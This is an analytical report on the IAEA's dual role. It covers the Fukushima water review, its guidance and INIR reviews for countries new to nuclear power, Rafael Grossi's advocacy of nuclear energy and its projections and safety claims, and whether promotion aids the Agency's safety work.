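Japan denied all this the next day. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regarding media report of a meeting with an alleged senior official* (2023) described the document as of unknown origin, and Arab News Japan's *Japan denies reported political donations to IAEA* (2023) said the government called the report "groundless". Global Times reported that China asked Tokyo for a convincing explanation and wanted the Agency's secretariat to respond. A denial from the accused government proves little, but the allegation deserves no weight because nobody seems to have authenticated the document or traced a payment.

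Japan's open payments to the Agency are a more reasonable concern. The newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun* questioned the report's credibility because the foreign ministry had sent the Agency 6.3 billion yen, then worth about €40 million. The government replied that Japan paid 7.758 per cent of the Agency's 2023 budget and China 14.505 per cent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Chief Cabinet Secretary Denies Neutrality Allegations in IAEA Report*.

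China opposed the discharge and paid nearly twice as much as Japan in compulsory contributions to the IAEA, so if those contributions bought findings, China would have had more influence. This argument doesn't cover voluntary gifts. It also doesn't answer a broader complaint, reported by Pacific Island Times, that states with nuclear industries fund the Agency. But China is one of those states, so this complaint can't easily explain a bias toward Japan in particular.

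### Monitoring and seafood since 2023

By 13 November 2026, TEPCO had released about 196,000 tonnes of treated water in 25 rounds, according to Xinhua's *Japan's cumulative release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater tops 190,000 tonnes* (2026). The latest round contained about 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium. At about 55,000 tonnes a year, TEPCO would need 22 years to empty the tanks even if it collected no more contaminated water.

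The task force visited again in December 2025. In its fifth report since the discharge began, it found that releases still met international standards. Nuclear Engineering International reported that agency staff at the site had confirmed that tritium in 19 batches was far below Japan's operating limit. TEPCO and government data also show tritium in seawater and fish far below national limits, according to Jiji Press' *IAEA Chief to Visit Japan from Tues. over Treated Water*.

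The additional sampling that Japan and the IAEA agreed on in September 2024 is more persuasive to critics than Japanese figures alone, because foreign experts come to Japan to take part and their laboratories analyse the samples. *Involvement of the IAEA During and After the Discharge* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, reports that six rounds had taken place by December 2025 and that the results agreed with the IAEA's 2023 conclusions.

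In February 2026 Chinese, Russian, South Korean and Swiss representatives helped select seafood samples at a port in Iwaki, south of the plant. The Agency published the results on 27 November and again found them consistent with its report, according to AiSeek's *IAEA Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026* (2026). Chinese participation makes it harder to argue that Japan is hiding contaminated fish, though a few samples can't rule out every local problem.

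These results have not ended the trade dispute. China banned Japanese seafood when the discharge began, and in August 2026 the head of Japan's fishing federation said that some countries and regions still restricted imports. He told members that lost markets might never recover and that the federation still opposed the discharge, according to Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026). Pacific campaigners also remained opposed and urged the Forum's leaders to take a strong stance before their 54th meeting, in Honiara, Ligaiula reported.

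### Does promotion explain the result?

There is little sign of bias in the IAEA's judgement of the radiation dose. Nobody has found an error that made the discharge look safer than it is, so the IAEA has had no such error to correct. The known simplifications mostly overstate the dose. However, the IAEA took 13 months after the first release to agree on the additional sampling with Japan, which was slow for a measure meant to answer distrust.

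Checks from outside the Agency are useful but incomplete. Laboratories in countries with different political interests have measured the same samples, but they work within a programme the Agency runs, and their measurements don't test TEPCO's model of how people are exposed. The Pacific panel has no mandate to promote nuclear energy, but its mid-2023 papers mainly objected to the justification for the discharge and the lack of alternatives, so its disagreement is only weak evidence against the dose estimate.

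The review's narrow scope is harder to excuse, though the IAEA's mandate to promote nuclear energy is only one possible reason for it. An agency devoted only to safety would also have depended on Japan's invitation, but it might have had less at stake. Nuclear plants in many countries discharge tritium into the sea, and a finding that Japan had failed to justify its discharge would have raised awkward questions for the industry the IAEA promotes.

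The Agency commented on the question it had excluded, when it could at least have stayed silent. In one paragraph of its report, it said it had not assessed the details of Japan's justification process, but also noted that Japan had followed a process that "justified the final choice".

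## How does the IAEA guide countries toward a first nuclear power plant?

The IAEA offers countries planning or building their first nuclear power plant a step-by-step guide called the Milestones Approach. If a government asks, the Agency also sends a team to review its preparations. The teams often find that a country is not ready. But they assess how well the government has prepared for nuclear power, not whether nuclear power is a good choice for the country, and the standard review format does not provide for advising a government to stop.

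Many countries could use the IAEA's guidance on starting a nuclear power programme. According to the agency's *International Status and Prospects for Nuclear Power 2025* (2025), 37 countries were at some stage of developing a programme in August 2025, and about 20 others had begun studying the option. Among the newcomers, only Belarus and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were operating a plant, while Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye were building one.

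### Three phases and 19 issues

The current edition of the IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024) divides a country's preparations for its first nuclear power plant into three phases, each ending at a milestone. The Agency first published the approach in 2007.

| Phase | Main work | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study energy needs, costs, sites and obligations, and report to the government | Ready to make a "knowledgeable commitment" to a nuclear power programme |
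| 2 | Pass laws, build up a regulator and choose the plant's owner | Ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract |
| 3 | Sign the contract, then license, build and test the plant | Ready to operate the plant |

The Agency expects all this to take at least 10 to 15 years for a large reactor. The country is then committed for about a century to operating the plant, dismantling it and disposing of its waste.

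A government has to deal with the same 19 issues in every phase. A few are physical, such as the site and the electricity grid. Most concern people, money and rules, including nuclear law, financing, staff, emergency plans, security, safeguards and radioactive waste. The Agency warns that neglecting any of the 19 can cause costly delays or make the project fail.

For example, in Phase 1 the government needs only a plan for an effectively independent regulator. By the end of Phase 2 the regulator should be able to license and inspect a plant, though it may still rely heavily on consultants or on a foreign regulator that has licensed a similar design. In Phase 3 it reviews the owner's safety analysis, decides whether to allow construction, inspects the work and decides whether the plant may run. The government should also have a plan for funding waste management before it commits to a programme.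 By the time the plant is ready to run, the government should have put that funding in place and made someone responsible for the spent fuel.

A coordinating group drawn from ministries, utilities and regulators carries out the Phase 1 studies. Its report should compare nuclear power with the alternatives and recognise the "non-zero possibility of a large radiological release". The government can then decide whether to go ahead. The Agency calls this group the Nuclear Energy Programme Implementing Organization, although it does these studies before the government has decided to have a programme.

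### Small modular reactors

The 2024 edition has a new annex on small modular reactors (SMRs), which are smaller and more standardised than conventional reactors. They appeal to countries whose grids or budgets are too small for a large plant. Estonia is considering them because of its small grid. Runnel, speaking for Estonia in the IAEA's *Navigating Nuclear Development*, calls the Milestones Approach "fully applicable" to SMRs.

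The Agency considers all 19 issues generally applicable to small modular reactors (SMRs), although a country may handle some of them differently. In 2017 Agency consultants identified several parts of the review criteria that might need adjusting, including siting, emergency planning, contracts and the seller's help with staff, fuel and waste. The annex concentrates on integrated pressurised water reactors and high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, two types in an advanced stage of development.

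The Agency expects an SMR to take less than the usual 10 to 15 years, but the guide acknowledges that the regulator and operator may have to learn faster as a result. Newcomers tend to want a proven design that a more experienced regulator has already licensed, because their own regulator can draw on the experienced regulator's work. A country that buys one of the first SMRs of a given design will have less of that work to draw on.

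### How a review works

An Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR) starts with a letter from the government, normally to the head of the Agency's promotional department, Nuclear Energy. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Preparing and Conducting an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* (2017) sets out the procedure. Eight to twelve months before the main visit, the country evaluates itself on all 19 infrastructure issues. Agency staff check whether documents support the country's claims, and two staff members visit to agree on the terms of the review.

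The main team usually has 8 to 11 members, including both Agency staff and outside experts. The Agency chooses them in consultation with the host country, but excludes the host's own experts and anyone who may have a conflict of interest. The team takes seven working days to interview officials and draft its report in a Phase 1 review, and eleven in a Phase 2 review. For each condition in the Agency's evaluation method, it decides whether the country still needs to take significant action, minor action or no action.

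If the country has not met a condition, the team makes a recommendation. The team can also make suggestions, which propose a different or better approach, and commend good practices. The government sees the findings during the visit and can comment on them. After the visit, it may correct factual errors but can't change the recommendations.

The Agency delivers the final report three or four months later and publishes it unless the government objects in writing within three months. A smaller team should return 18 to 30 months after the main visit to check progress.

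An INIR is not a safety inspection. According to the guidelines, its results are not a "release stamp" certifying the quality of a country's work. A team can check that officials have looked for possible sites, for example, but whether they did so properly is a question for a specialist review.

### The missions so far

The Agency carried out the first mission in Jordan in 2009 and had completed 30 in 21 countries by April 2020, counting follow-ups. At least 11 more have taken place since, for a total of at least 41 in at least 26 countries. The later missions include a follow-up in Sri Lanka in July 2025, announced by the IAEA (2025), and a first review in El Salvador in May 2026, reported in *IAEA Completes First INIR Mission In Central America* (Dalton, 2026).

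The table sorts the 25 earlier hosts using the list of reports on the IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)* page, as it stood in August 2025.

| Host's position | At least one published report | No published report |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a first plant | Belarus, UAE | None |
| Building a first plant | Egypt, Uzbekistan (since June 2026) | Bangladesh, Türkiye |
| Not yet building | Estonia, Ghana, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Niger, the Philippines, Poland, Sri Lanka, Sudan, Uganda | Indonesia, Malaysia, Morocco, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Viet Nam |
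| Already had reactors | South Africa | None |

Governments have become more willing to have their mission reports published. The Agency has published reports from only 8 of the 22 missions before 2018, but from 7 of the next 8. The exception is the 2018 review of Saudi Arabia, which a Saudi official called timely and helpful, according to the IAEA. Under the current rule, the Saudi government presumably objected to publication.

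In an account of its first decade of reviews, the IAEA reports that most countries in Phase 1 had not worked out what the necessary laws, institutions and training would cost. Some officials cited a law as evidence that they met a condition, but the review team needed to know what they had done to carry it out. Most Phase 2 teams found that the regulator and the future operator needed more expertise in licensing and in overseeing construction. In several countries, the plant project was further along than the infrastructure meant to make it safe.

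South Africa has run two reactors since 1985, but an IAEA team that visited in 2013 found that the country still needed to amend its nuclear law, improve its regulatory framework, settle how it would buy new reactors and plan better for staffing.

### Building before the preparations are complete

Uzbekistan decided to develop nuclear power in 2018 and hosted a Phase 2 review in 2021. It now plans two SMRs and two large reactors. In June 2026 Grossi attended the ceremony for the first concrete pour, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

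A follow-up team then examined what Uzbekistan had done about the 2021 recommendations and suggestions. It found progress, but the country still had to finish strengthening its regulator and complete its feasibility studies, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights Uzbekistan's nuclear infrastructure progress*. Uzbekistan had started building with some of this work unfinished, although under the IAEA's sequence a regulator should be able to license and inspect a plant by the end of Phase 2, before the country signs a contract.

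This shows how little a review can do to slow a project. The Agency recommends a follow-up within 30 months, but Uzbekistan's came about five years after the main mission. Under the guidelines, a follow-up team can't make new recommendations and can only record whether the country has completed each old one, is still working on it or has done nothing. None of this proves that the plant will be unsafe, since every new regulator has to keep developing and the remaining work may be modest.

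A Phase 2 review tests whether a country is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract, but other governments asked for one after they had chosen a supplier. In December 2009, the UAE chose a South Korean-led consortium to build its plant, and it had its review in 2011. Türkiye signed an agreement with Russia for its plant in 2010 and hosted its review in 2013. Egypt signed one in 2015 and hosted its review in 2019. The review teams could still help these countries find gaps in their preparations.

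The Agency can't make a government ask earlier, but in its account of the first decade it warns that projects that move ahead before their infrastructure is ready face extra risks, delays and costs.

### Countries that stopped

Viet Nam went further through the process than most countries without a plant. It hosted a Phase 1 review in 2009, a Phase 2 review in 2012 and a follow-up in 2014. Its National Assembly cancelled the project in November 2016, and the government gave economic reasons. By August 2025, Viet Nam and Malaysia, which hosted a review in 2016, had both decided to restart their programmes.

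The reviews may have helped Vietnamese officials see how much work and money the plant would need, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did because none of the three reports is public.

The first four countries to host an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR) were Jordan, Indonesia, Viet Nam and Thailand, in 2009 and 2010. In August 2025, about 15 years later, none of them was operating or building a nuclear power plant. Hosting a review clearly doesn't commit a country to building one. But the Agency attributes stalled programmes to changes of government, new forecasts of electricity demand, lack of finance, public opposition and weak grids, not to its own advice.

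### Does the approach assume that a country will build?

Critics of the approach can cite the Agency's own wording as evidence that it favours nuclear power. It publishes the Milestones guide in a series meant "to further the use of nuclear technologies". Its account of the first decade describes the reasons programmes stall as factors that "inhibit progress", and recommends sound energy planning "to support nuclear power as a viable and long-term option", although such planning might also show that a country would do better with something else. On public opposition, it advises governments to highlight the benefits of nuclear power and address safety concerns openly. That advice is reasonable once a government has chosen nuclear power, but Phase 1 is for governments that are still deciding.

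The announcements are also more favorable than the reports. The Agency's standard terms provide for a joint web story with the host, so the government under review contributes to the first account most people will read. After the 2018 mission to Niger, Power Technology reported that the team had found a "strong commitment" to developing nuclear infrastructure. The Agency announced that Sri Lanka was "making progress", and Dalton reported "notable progress" in El Salvador. A country can be truly committed and making real progress while still decades from being able to run a reactor.

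A review also leads to more work for the Agency. The country's response becomes the basis for a plan of further assistance, which a team of 15 to 20 staff from several departments typically supports. The Agency calls a review the start of "a long and strategic partnership". Its staff therefore have much more reason to find problems they can help solve than to conclude that a country should give up on nuclear power.

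Defenders can answer that unwelcome facts are a large part of what the Agency provides. At the 2006 seminar, for example, Hibbs's East African delegate raised his estimate of how long a first plant would take from ten years to thirty. His first estimate implied a plant by 2016, but in August 2025 no East African country was operating or building one, so the longer estimate looks much more realistic.

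The story is limited evidence about the present system, though, because the seminar took place a year before the first Milestones guide and three years before the first INIR. According to Hibbs, the delegate also only postponed his country's plant and did not abandon it.

### Could a review advise against going ahead?

No published INIR report appears to have advised a government to abandon nuclear power. The Agency considers embarking on a nuclear power programme a country's "sovereign decision". In its guidelines, it also tells reviewers to make achievable recommendations based on the Milestones Approach, which describes what a country must do to reach the next stage.

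The form for a Phase 1 review makes it awkward for a country to decide against nuclear power. According to the guide, a country reaches the first milestone when it can make an informed decision either way. Yet the first condition on the form asks for a clear government statement of "its intent to develop a nuclear power programme", and another asks for a report "defining and justifying the national strategy for nuclear power". A government that studied all 19 issues carefully and chose to build wind farms instead would have made the informed decision that Phase 1 is meant to support, but on a literal reading it would fail both conditions.

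The Agency has since read the first condition more loosely, explaining that a nuclear policy in Phase 1 means only that the government is considering the option. A team can also mark most conditions as needing significant action, in effect telling a government that it is not ready without overstepping the team's role. A finance minister who doubts the project could use such a report to support those doubts.

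That is still different from advising a country not to build. A poor country with a small grid could train a competent regulator, pass good laws and arrange the financing, and still pay far more for electricity than it needed to. The government is supposed to compare the alternatives in its Phase 1 report, but the review team mainly checks that it has done so, not that it reached the right answer. A government that wants a second opinion on whether to build needs to get it from someone else.

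## Has the IAEA become an advocate for nuclear power under Rafael Grossi?

Yes, Grossi has publicly argued for nuclear power since he took office in December 2019, although the Agency's review teams avoid telling a government whether it is a good choice. He has made the case to climate negotiators, development banks and technology companies, and some of his claims about safety and growth go beyond the evidence. Nobody has shown that his advocacy changed any of the Agency's safety findings.

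### From climate talks to data centres

Within weeks of becoming Director General, Grossi went to the UN's COP25 climate talks in Madrid, although he had been told that people there did not want to hear from him. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA's presence is expanding, says Grossi* (2021), he said such conferences had been an "exclusion zone" for the nuclear sector and planned a much more visible presence at the next one, in Glasgow. His predecessor, Yukiya Amano, had already expanded the Agency's help to countries considering a first plant, and Grossi mainly added publicity. He said the Agency had perhaps been "a bit more subdued" in the past.

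At COP28 in Dubai in December 2023, 22 countries pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. Governments made this pledge, although CounterPunch calls it the IAEA's plan. Grossi campaigned for the same cause there, saying that the world could reach net zero emissions by 2050 only with "swift, sustained and significant investment in nuclear energy". That is a forecast about costs and politics, which the Agency's expertise in reactor safety can't settle. In March 2024 the Agency and the Belgian government hosted a summit in Brussels to promote nuclear energy, and France agreed to host a second in Paris in March 2026.

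In June 2025 the World Bank dropped its longstanding refusal to finance nuclear power and signed an agreement with the IAEA to cooperate on nuclear energy in developing countries. The bank is now considering supporting life extensions for existing plants and the development of advanced modular reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*. A lender needs to know whether a plant is a sensible investment for a particular country, and the Agency's reviews of countries new to nuclear power don't assess this.

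In December 2025 the Agency held its first symposium on artificial intelligence and nuclear energy. Nuclear Engineering International counted 252 registered organisations, including 13 AI and technology companies, 59 reactor operators, suppliers and developers, 29 regulators and eight NGOs. Grossi told attendees that nuclear power was the only energy source that could meet all the needs of data centres, and called the partnership "Atoms for Algorithms". He also said many newcomer countries were exploring AI as well as nuclear energy. Electricity demand from data centres is expected to double by 2030, but on the Agency's own timetable a newcomer starting now would finish its first large plant well after that.

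### Is he only doing his job?

Grossi can fairly say that promoting nuclear energy is part of his job under Article II of the Statute. He also says that members ask for this work. In 2021 he described the Agency as a kind of consultant to countries that want their options evaluated and pay their contributions. Its staff, he said, "are not selling anything". Member states have not tried to restrain him. In November 2025 the *EU Statement* (2025) commended his leadership and called the Agency's role indispensable.

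This defence applies better to helping governments that have asked for advice than to persuading governments that haven't. The 22 countries that first signed the tripling pledge were only about an eighth of the Agency's members. Article II doesn't require the Director General to claim that nuclear power is safer than its competitors. Grossi tried to distinguish the Agency from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body whose role he called "clearly promotional", but in the same speech he listed promotion among the Agency's own functions.

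The main objection is that a safety authority should not campaign for the technology whose risks it judges, as the campaigner Linda Pentz Gunter argues in CounterPunch. The objection is strongest when Grossi talks about safety, because listeners can't tell whether he is reporting an expert finding or promoting nuclear power. Grossi himself told the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita in June 2026 that people usually trust the IAEA more than national governments, and that a country wanting a nuclear plant would not be trusted without the Agency's safety checks (*Szef MAEA o Zaporożu*, 2026).

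### Is nuclear power "safer than every other option"?

Grossi told the UN General Assembly in his annual report on 23 October 2026 that nuclear energy was as safe as solar and "safer than every other option", according to ABC News' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (2026).

Analysts usually test such a claim by dividing deaths by the electricity produced. Our World in Data, a research group, publishes a widely used comparison that includes deaths from accidents and air pollution. It gives about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) for coal, 18 for oil, 4.6 for biomass, 2.8 for gas, 1.3 for hydropower, 0.04 for wind, 0.03 for nuclear power and 0.02 for solar. On those figures Grossi is right, but the nuclear figure depends heavily on how many deaths the analyst attributes to Chernobyl.

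The world's reactors have generated very roughly 100,000 TWh since the 1960s, so every 1,000 deaths adds about 0.01 deaths per TWh. That total equals about 37 years of output at the 2025 level, a record 2,702 TWh, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). The table combines several estimates for Chernobyl with about 2,300 deaths linked to the Fukushima evacuation, and leaves out smaller accidents and uranium mining.

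| Chernobyl deaths | Nuclear deaths per TWh | Nuclear power's rank among the eight sources |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (roughly those attributed directly to radiation by 2005) | 0.02 | Level with solar, ahead of wind |
| 4,000 (most exposed groups) | 0.06 | Third, behind solar and wind |
| 9,000 (three worst-affected countries) | 0.11 | Third |
| 16,000 (Europe) | 0.18 | Third |
| 60,000 (higher estimate, using UNSCEAR's collective dose) | 0.62 | Third |
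| 1,000,000 (Yablokov's book) | 10.0 | Sixth, ahead of oil and coal |

Grossi's claim therefore holds only if the Chernobyl toll is very low. With the figure of 4,000 that the Agency publicised in 2005, nuclear power has a slightly higher death rate than wind. Excluding deaths from the Fukushima evacuation would make the two rates equal, at 0.04.

An analyst who accepts modelled deaths for coal would also be inconsistent to count only the documented deaths from Chernobyl. Nearly all the deaths attributed to coal are estimated from models of air pollution, and nobody can identify the individual victims of either coal pollution or low-level fallout.

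Hydropower's place in the ranking also depends on a single disaster. Most of its rate of 1.3 comes from the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China, which killed well over 100,000 people by the estimate used. Without Banqiao, hydropower would be about as safe as wind, and nuclear power would drop to fourth under most of these death tolls.

The difference in deaths between nuclear power and wind is small compared with the difference between either of them and coal. Generating 100 TWh a year would cause about 2,500 deaths a year with coal, four with wind and, if Chernobyl killed 4,000 people, six with nuclear power. If Chernobyl killed 60,000, the nuclear figure would be 62. Grossi could have said that nuclear power is far safer than fossil fuels and broadly comparable with wind and solar, which almost any credible estimate would support. His stronger claim errs toward reassurance, as the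 Agency's public statements about Chernobyl did.

### Do the Agency's projections run high?

In the same speech, Grossi said that the use of nuclear power could more than triple by 2060. That figure comes from the more optimistic of the Agency's two published projections. Liu and Meng's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *报告：全球核电装机容量到2060年可能增长两倍*, puts global capacity at the end of 2025 at 377.1 gigawatts (GW; a large reactor is about 1 GW). The Agency's high projection for 2060 is 1,284 GW, 3.4 times as much, and its low projection is 696 GW, less than double.

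Earlier projections were often too high. *Development of nuclear power plants*, an IAEA paper written when reactors supplied 17 per cent of the world's electricity, reported that countries were adding plants more slowly than "even the more pessimistic earlier forecasts". In 2008 the IAEA expected nuclear capacity to grow from 372 GW to between 473 and 748 GW by 2030. It cited the "excellent" safety record of the reactors then on the market as one reason for optimism.

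The world is very unlikely to reach even the bottom of that range. At the end of 2024 it had 377 GW in operation, 64.4 GW under construction and 19.7 GW in suspended operation, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*. If all of those reactors were running by 2030 and none had closed, the total would be about 461 GW. The 2011 Fukushima accident explains part of the shortfall, since several governments then turned away from nuclear power. But a low case should allow for foreseeable setbacks, including a major accident.

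The Agency became more cautious after Fukushima. When it published its 2023 projections for nuclear capacity, it said that development over the previous decade had stayed within its earlier ranges, Nuclear Engineering International reported. But those ranges were wide. The 2020 edition projected between 363 and 715 GW by 2050, from a 7 per cent fall to an 82 per cent rise (American Nuclear Society's *IAEA* (2020)).

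In 2021 the Agency raised its projections for nuclear capacity for the first time since Fukushima (American Nuclear Society, *IAEA projects increase in nuclear’s growth for second year in a row*, 2022). By 2024 the range for 2050 was 514 to 950 GW (World Nuclear News, *IAEA raises nuclear growth projections, with SMRs taking growing share*). In September 2026 the Agency raised its projections for the sixth year running, and the high case for 2050 reached 1,045 GW (Yicai, *国际原子能机构连续第六年上调全球核电增长预期*, 2026). The high case has grown by 46 per cent in six years, while the world's actual capacity has barely changed.

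Even the Agency's low case assumes a considerable revival of nuclear power. The World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* describes this case as essentially "business-as-usual", and puts the 2026 projection for 2050 at 14 per cent above the previous year's, which makes it about 640 GW. Reaching that level would require the world to add more than 10 GW a year on top of replacing the reactors that close, and 45 per cent of today's reactors have already run for more than 40 years. Over the five years to 2024, the world added an average of 5.9 GW a year, although the number of reactors under construction suggests that the pace will increase.

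Promotion is only one possible reason for these errors. Salisbury CND, a local anti-nuclear group, includes the abstract of a study in its post *Nuclear* (2026). The study finds that projections of strong nuclear growth have recurred since the 1970s, including those from the IAEA, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and models used by the UN's climate panel. Such projections often assumed large cost reductions.

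The IEA covers every kind of energy and has no specific mandate to promote nuclear power. Under existing policies, it expects nuclear capacity to grow by 73 per cent between 2024 and 2050, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power is making a comeback, says IEA*. The IAEA's low case implies growth of about 70 per cent from 2025. The similarity gives the IAEA's projection some support, but the two forecasts are not fully independent, because the IAEA's 2023 edition took its wider energy projections partly from the IEA.

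The Agency's economists also publish projections that fall short of the COP28 goal of tripling nuclear capacity by 2050. Even their high case for that year is only about 2.8 times today's capacity. One of them, Jessica Callen-Kovtunova, pointed out in 2025 that the high case would require 26 GW of new capacity a year, more than four times the recent average. The World Nuclear Association, by contrast, projects up to 1,457 GW by 2050. Grossi exaggerates the outlook mainly when he presents the high case to the public without the low one.

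### Warnings from Zaporizhzhia

The IAEA has said much more about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant than an agency that cared only about the industry's image would have. Russian forces have held the six-reactor plant since March 2022, and IAEA experts have been stationed there since that September. All six reactors are in cold shutdown, but the plant still needs electricity to cool its fuel, as Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) explains.

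On 25 November 2026 the Zaporizhzhia plant lost its only remaining outside power line, reportedly because of military activity. It was the 28th such loss of the war. Four of the plant's 19 emergency diesel generators started automatically. Staff later shut down two of them to save fuel, switched off the heating on site in freezing weather and stopped the pumps that remove heat from the reactors. The coolant slowly warmed, so they planned to restart the pumps from time to time. The next day the Agency estimated that the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days (World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026)).

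The Agency then negotiated a local ceasefire, its ninth there, so crews could repair the line. Power returned on the evening of 5 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026). This was valuable safety work that no national regulator could have done. Grossi's public warnings helped keep attention on it and were a reminder that a reactor can be dangerous in a war even when it is switched off.

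Grossi's warnings conflict with his advocacy less than they might, because he blames the fighting. "The problem is not nuclear energy," he has said of Ukraine. Gunter replies in CounterPunch that wind farms and solar panels would pose no such danger. She is right about this, though a large dam could. The problem is not confined to Ukraine. Grossi told the Board in June that a drone had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May 2026, and that the plant had then needed backup diesel power (IAEA (2026)).

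Grossi's safety claim doesn't account for these episodes, because deaths per terawatt-hour measure past harm and a near miss leaves the figure unchanged. In his October speech he called Zaporizhzhia's position "precarious" and also said nuclear power was safer than nearly everything else. Both statements can be true, but a country deciding whether to build a reactor near a hostile neighbour needs to give the danger at Zaporizhzhia much more weight than a historical average does.

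### The campaign for UN Secretary-General

Grossi is also one of eight candidates to succeed António Guterres, whose term as UN Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. A candidate needs at least nine votes in the 15-member Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members. Grossi came second in an earlier poll, with nine members encouraging him and four discouraging him, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026). In the tenth straw poll, on 30 November, seven members favoured him and eight opposed him, including three permanent members. Most diplomats are now focused on two other candidates, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates (ABC News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026).

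The candidacy gives him a personal reason to avoid offending the permanent members, all of which have nuclear industries. But it explains his advocacy poorly, because he was already making the case for nuclear power at COP25 in 2019. The complaints that seem to have hurt him are also about issues other than this advocacy. Iran accuses the Agency of biased reporting on its nuclear programme, and the South China Morning Post reported that Beijing considers him too close to Washington.

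### Has the advocacy changed a safety finding?

There is no known case of the IAEA altering a standard, a review or a dose estimate to suit its campaign for nuclear power, and Gunter doesn't name one. Grossi spoke well of the discharge method for Fukushima's water before the Agency had finished reviewing it, but the review's dose estimate has held up. This is only moderately reassuring, because pressure inside an organisation rarely leaves a public record.

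A conflict between promotion and safety is most likely to appear over small modular reactors. At the AI symposium, Grossi said that their "enhanced safety systems" meant they could operate close to industrial zones, including data-centre campuses. A regulator has to judge case by case how close to a reactor people can safely live and work, based on its design, its site and the emergency plan. Grossi gave technology companies a favourable general answer before most such designs had any operating record.

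Smaller reactor designs may well justify smaller emergency zones. But the Agency will help write the guidance that governments use to set those zones, and Grossi has already told potential customers to expect smaller ones. If the guidance allows reactors closer to homes and workplaces than experienced national regulators accept for the same designs, critics will have evidence, which they now lack, that the Agency's promotion of nuclear power is influencing its safety work.

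## Does promotion make the Agency's safety work stronger?

Promotion probably helps, mainly because assistance gives governments a reason to belong to the Agency and gives its staff access to their nuclear programmes. But the evidence is mostly indirect. The best-known statistical studies test whether nuclear assistance spreads weapons, not whether it makes reactors safer, and a country that has renounced weapons can still run a dangerous reactor.

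### Four ways promotion could help

Governments may join the Agency for the assistance and then take safety more seriously than they would have on their own. There is good evidence that assistance attracts members. Hibbs reports that the share of states receiving it rose from 20 per cent in 1980 to nearly 100 per cent in 1990. To confirm that assistance also leads governments to take safety more seriously, researchers would need to compare countries that received help with similar ones that did not, and see which went on to host reviews or build competent regulators.

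There is less evidence that membership then leads to safety commitments. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty on reactor safety, has only about half as many parties as the Agency has members. Many of the states outside the convention have no power reactors and little reason to join. Still, a government can accept the Agency's help without joining the convention.

Assistance can also carry safety conditions, since the Agency's standards bind the operations it assists. Scoop's *Cablegate* (2006) reproduces a US diplomatic cable in which Agency staff say that technical departments review each request for its safety, security and environmental effects, and check that the country has the basic infrastructure. The cable mentions no government that fixed a hazard to avoid losing a project, which would be the best proof that the conditions work. The Agency's lawyers listed four countries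 whose assistance the Board had suspended: Israel in 1981, Iraq in 1990, Yugoslavia in 1992 and North Korea in 1994. Those suspensions followed wars, a military attack or a dispute over weapons inspections, not neglect of a reactor.

Safety conditions are awkward to enforce because withdrawing safety advice from a badly run plant could make it more dangerous. Unlike a body that gave only safety advice, an agency that also promotes nuclear technology could withhold something else, such as help with industrial uses of radiation. But strict conditions can drive governments away. In 1979 the Board began requiring recipients to sign agreements assuring that their projects were peaceful, and Hibbs says a few states gave up future assistance on principle.

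Sharing staff between promotion and safety work may also help. An engineer who has helped a government plan its first plant knows what the regulator will have to check. Evidence that the Agency caught hazards or saved money because the same people did both jobs would make this argument convincing. The Agency's reviews of newcomer states offer some support, since its promotional department runs them and they still expose weak regulators.

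But experts can cooperate without having the same employer, as they did when they drafted the Agency's safety principles. The benefit of sharing staff also shrinks as the Agency separates its promotional and safety departments more strictly, and that separation is its main internal protection against a conflict of interest.

Finally, a promoter has reason to fear an accident anywhere, because one plant's failure hurts the whole industry. Fischer writes that Western demand for new plants had already fallen sharply by the early 1980s and shrank nearly to zero after Chernobyl. If this fear improves safety, it should lead promoters to press for precautions before an accident, when the danger seems remote. The Agency's staff did so in the 1960s, when they sought binding standards. But according to Fischer, governments with advanced nuclear industries tended to keep the Agency at a distance when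 nuclear energy was doing well and accepted a bigger role for it when things went badly.

The same fear can make the Agency less candid after an accident, because playing down an accident protects the industry's reputation, just as preventing one does. This could explain why the Agency asked governments for more power over safety but, in 2005, publicised a Chernobyl death toll that left out more than half of the projected deaths. It is also a reason to trust the Agency's advice on preventing accidents more than its public statements about their victims.

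### Does nuclear assistance spread weapons?

Under the Agency's founding bargain, countries received nuclear help and promised not to use it for weapons. Brown and Kaplow (2014) tested part of this bargain in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, using data on the Agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972. They expected some projects to make a weapons programme cheaper and therefore more likely. They found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The effect was statistically significant and large enough to matter. Because this result concerns fuel-cycle projects, it is not evidence against the Agency's work on crops or cancer.

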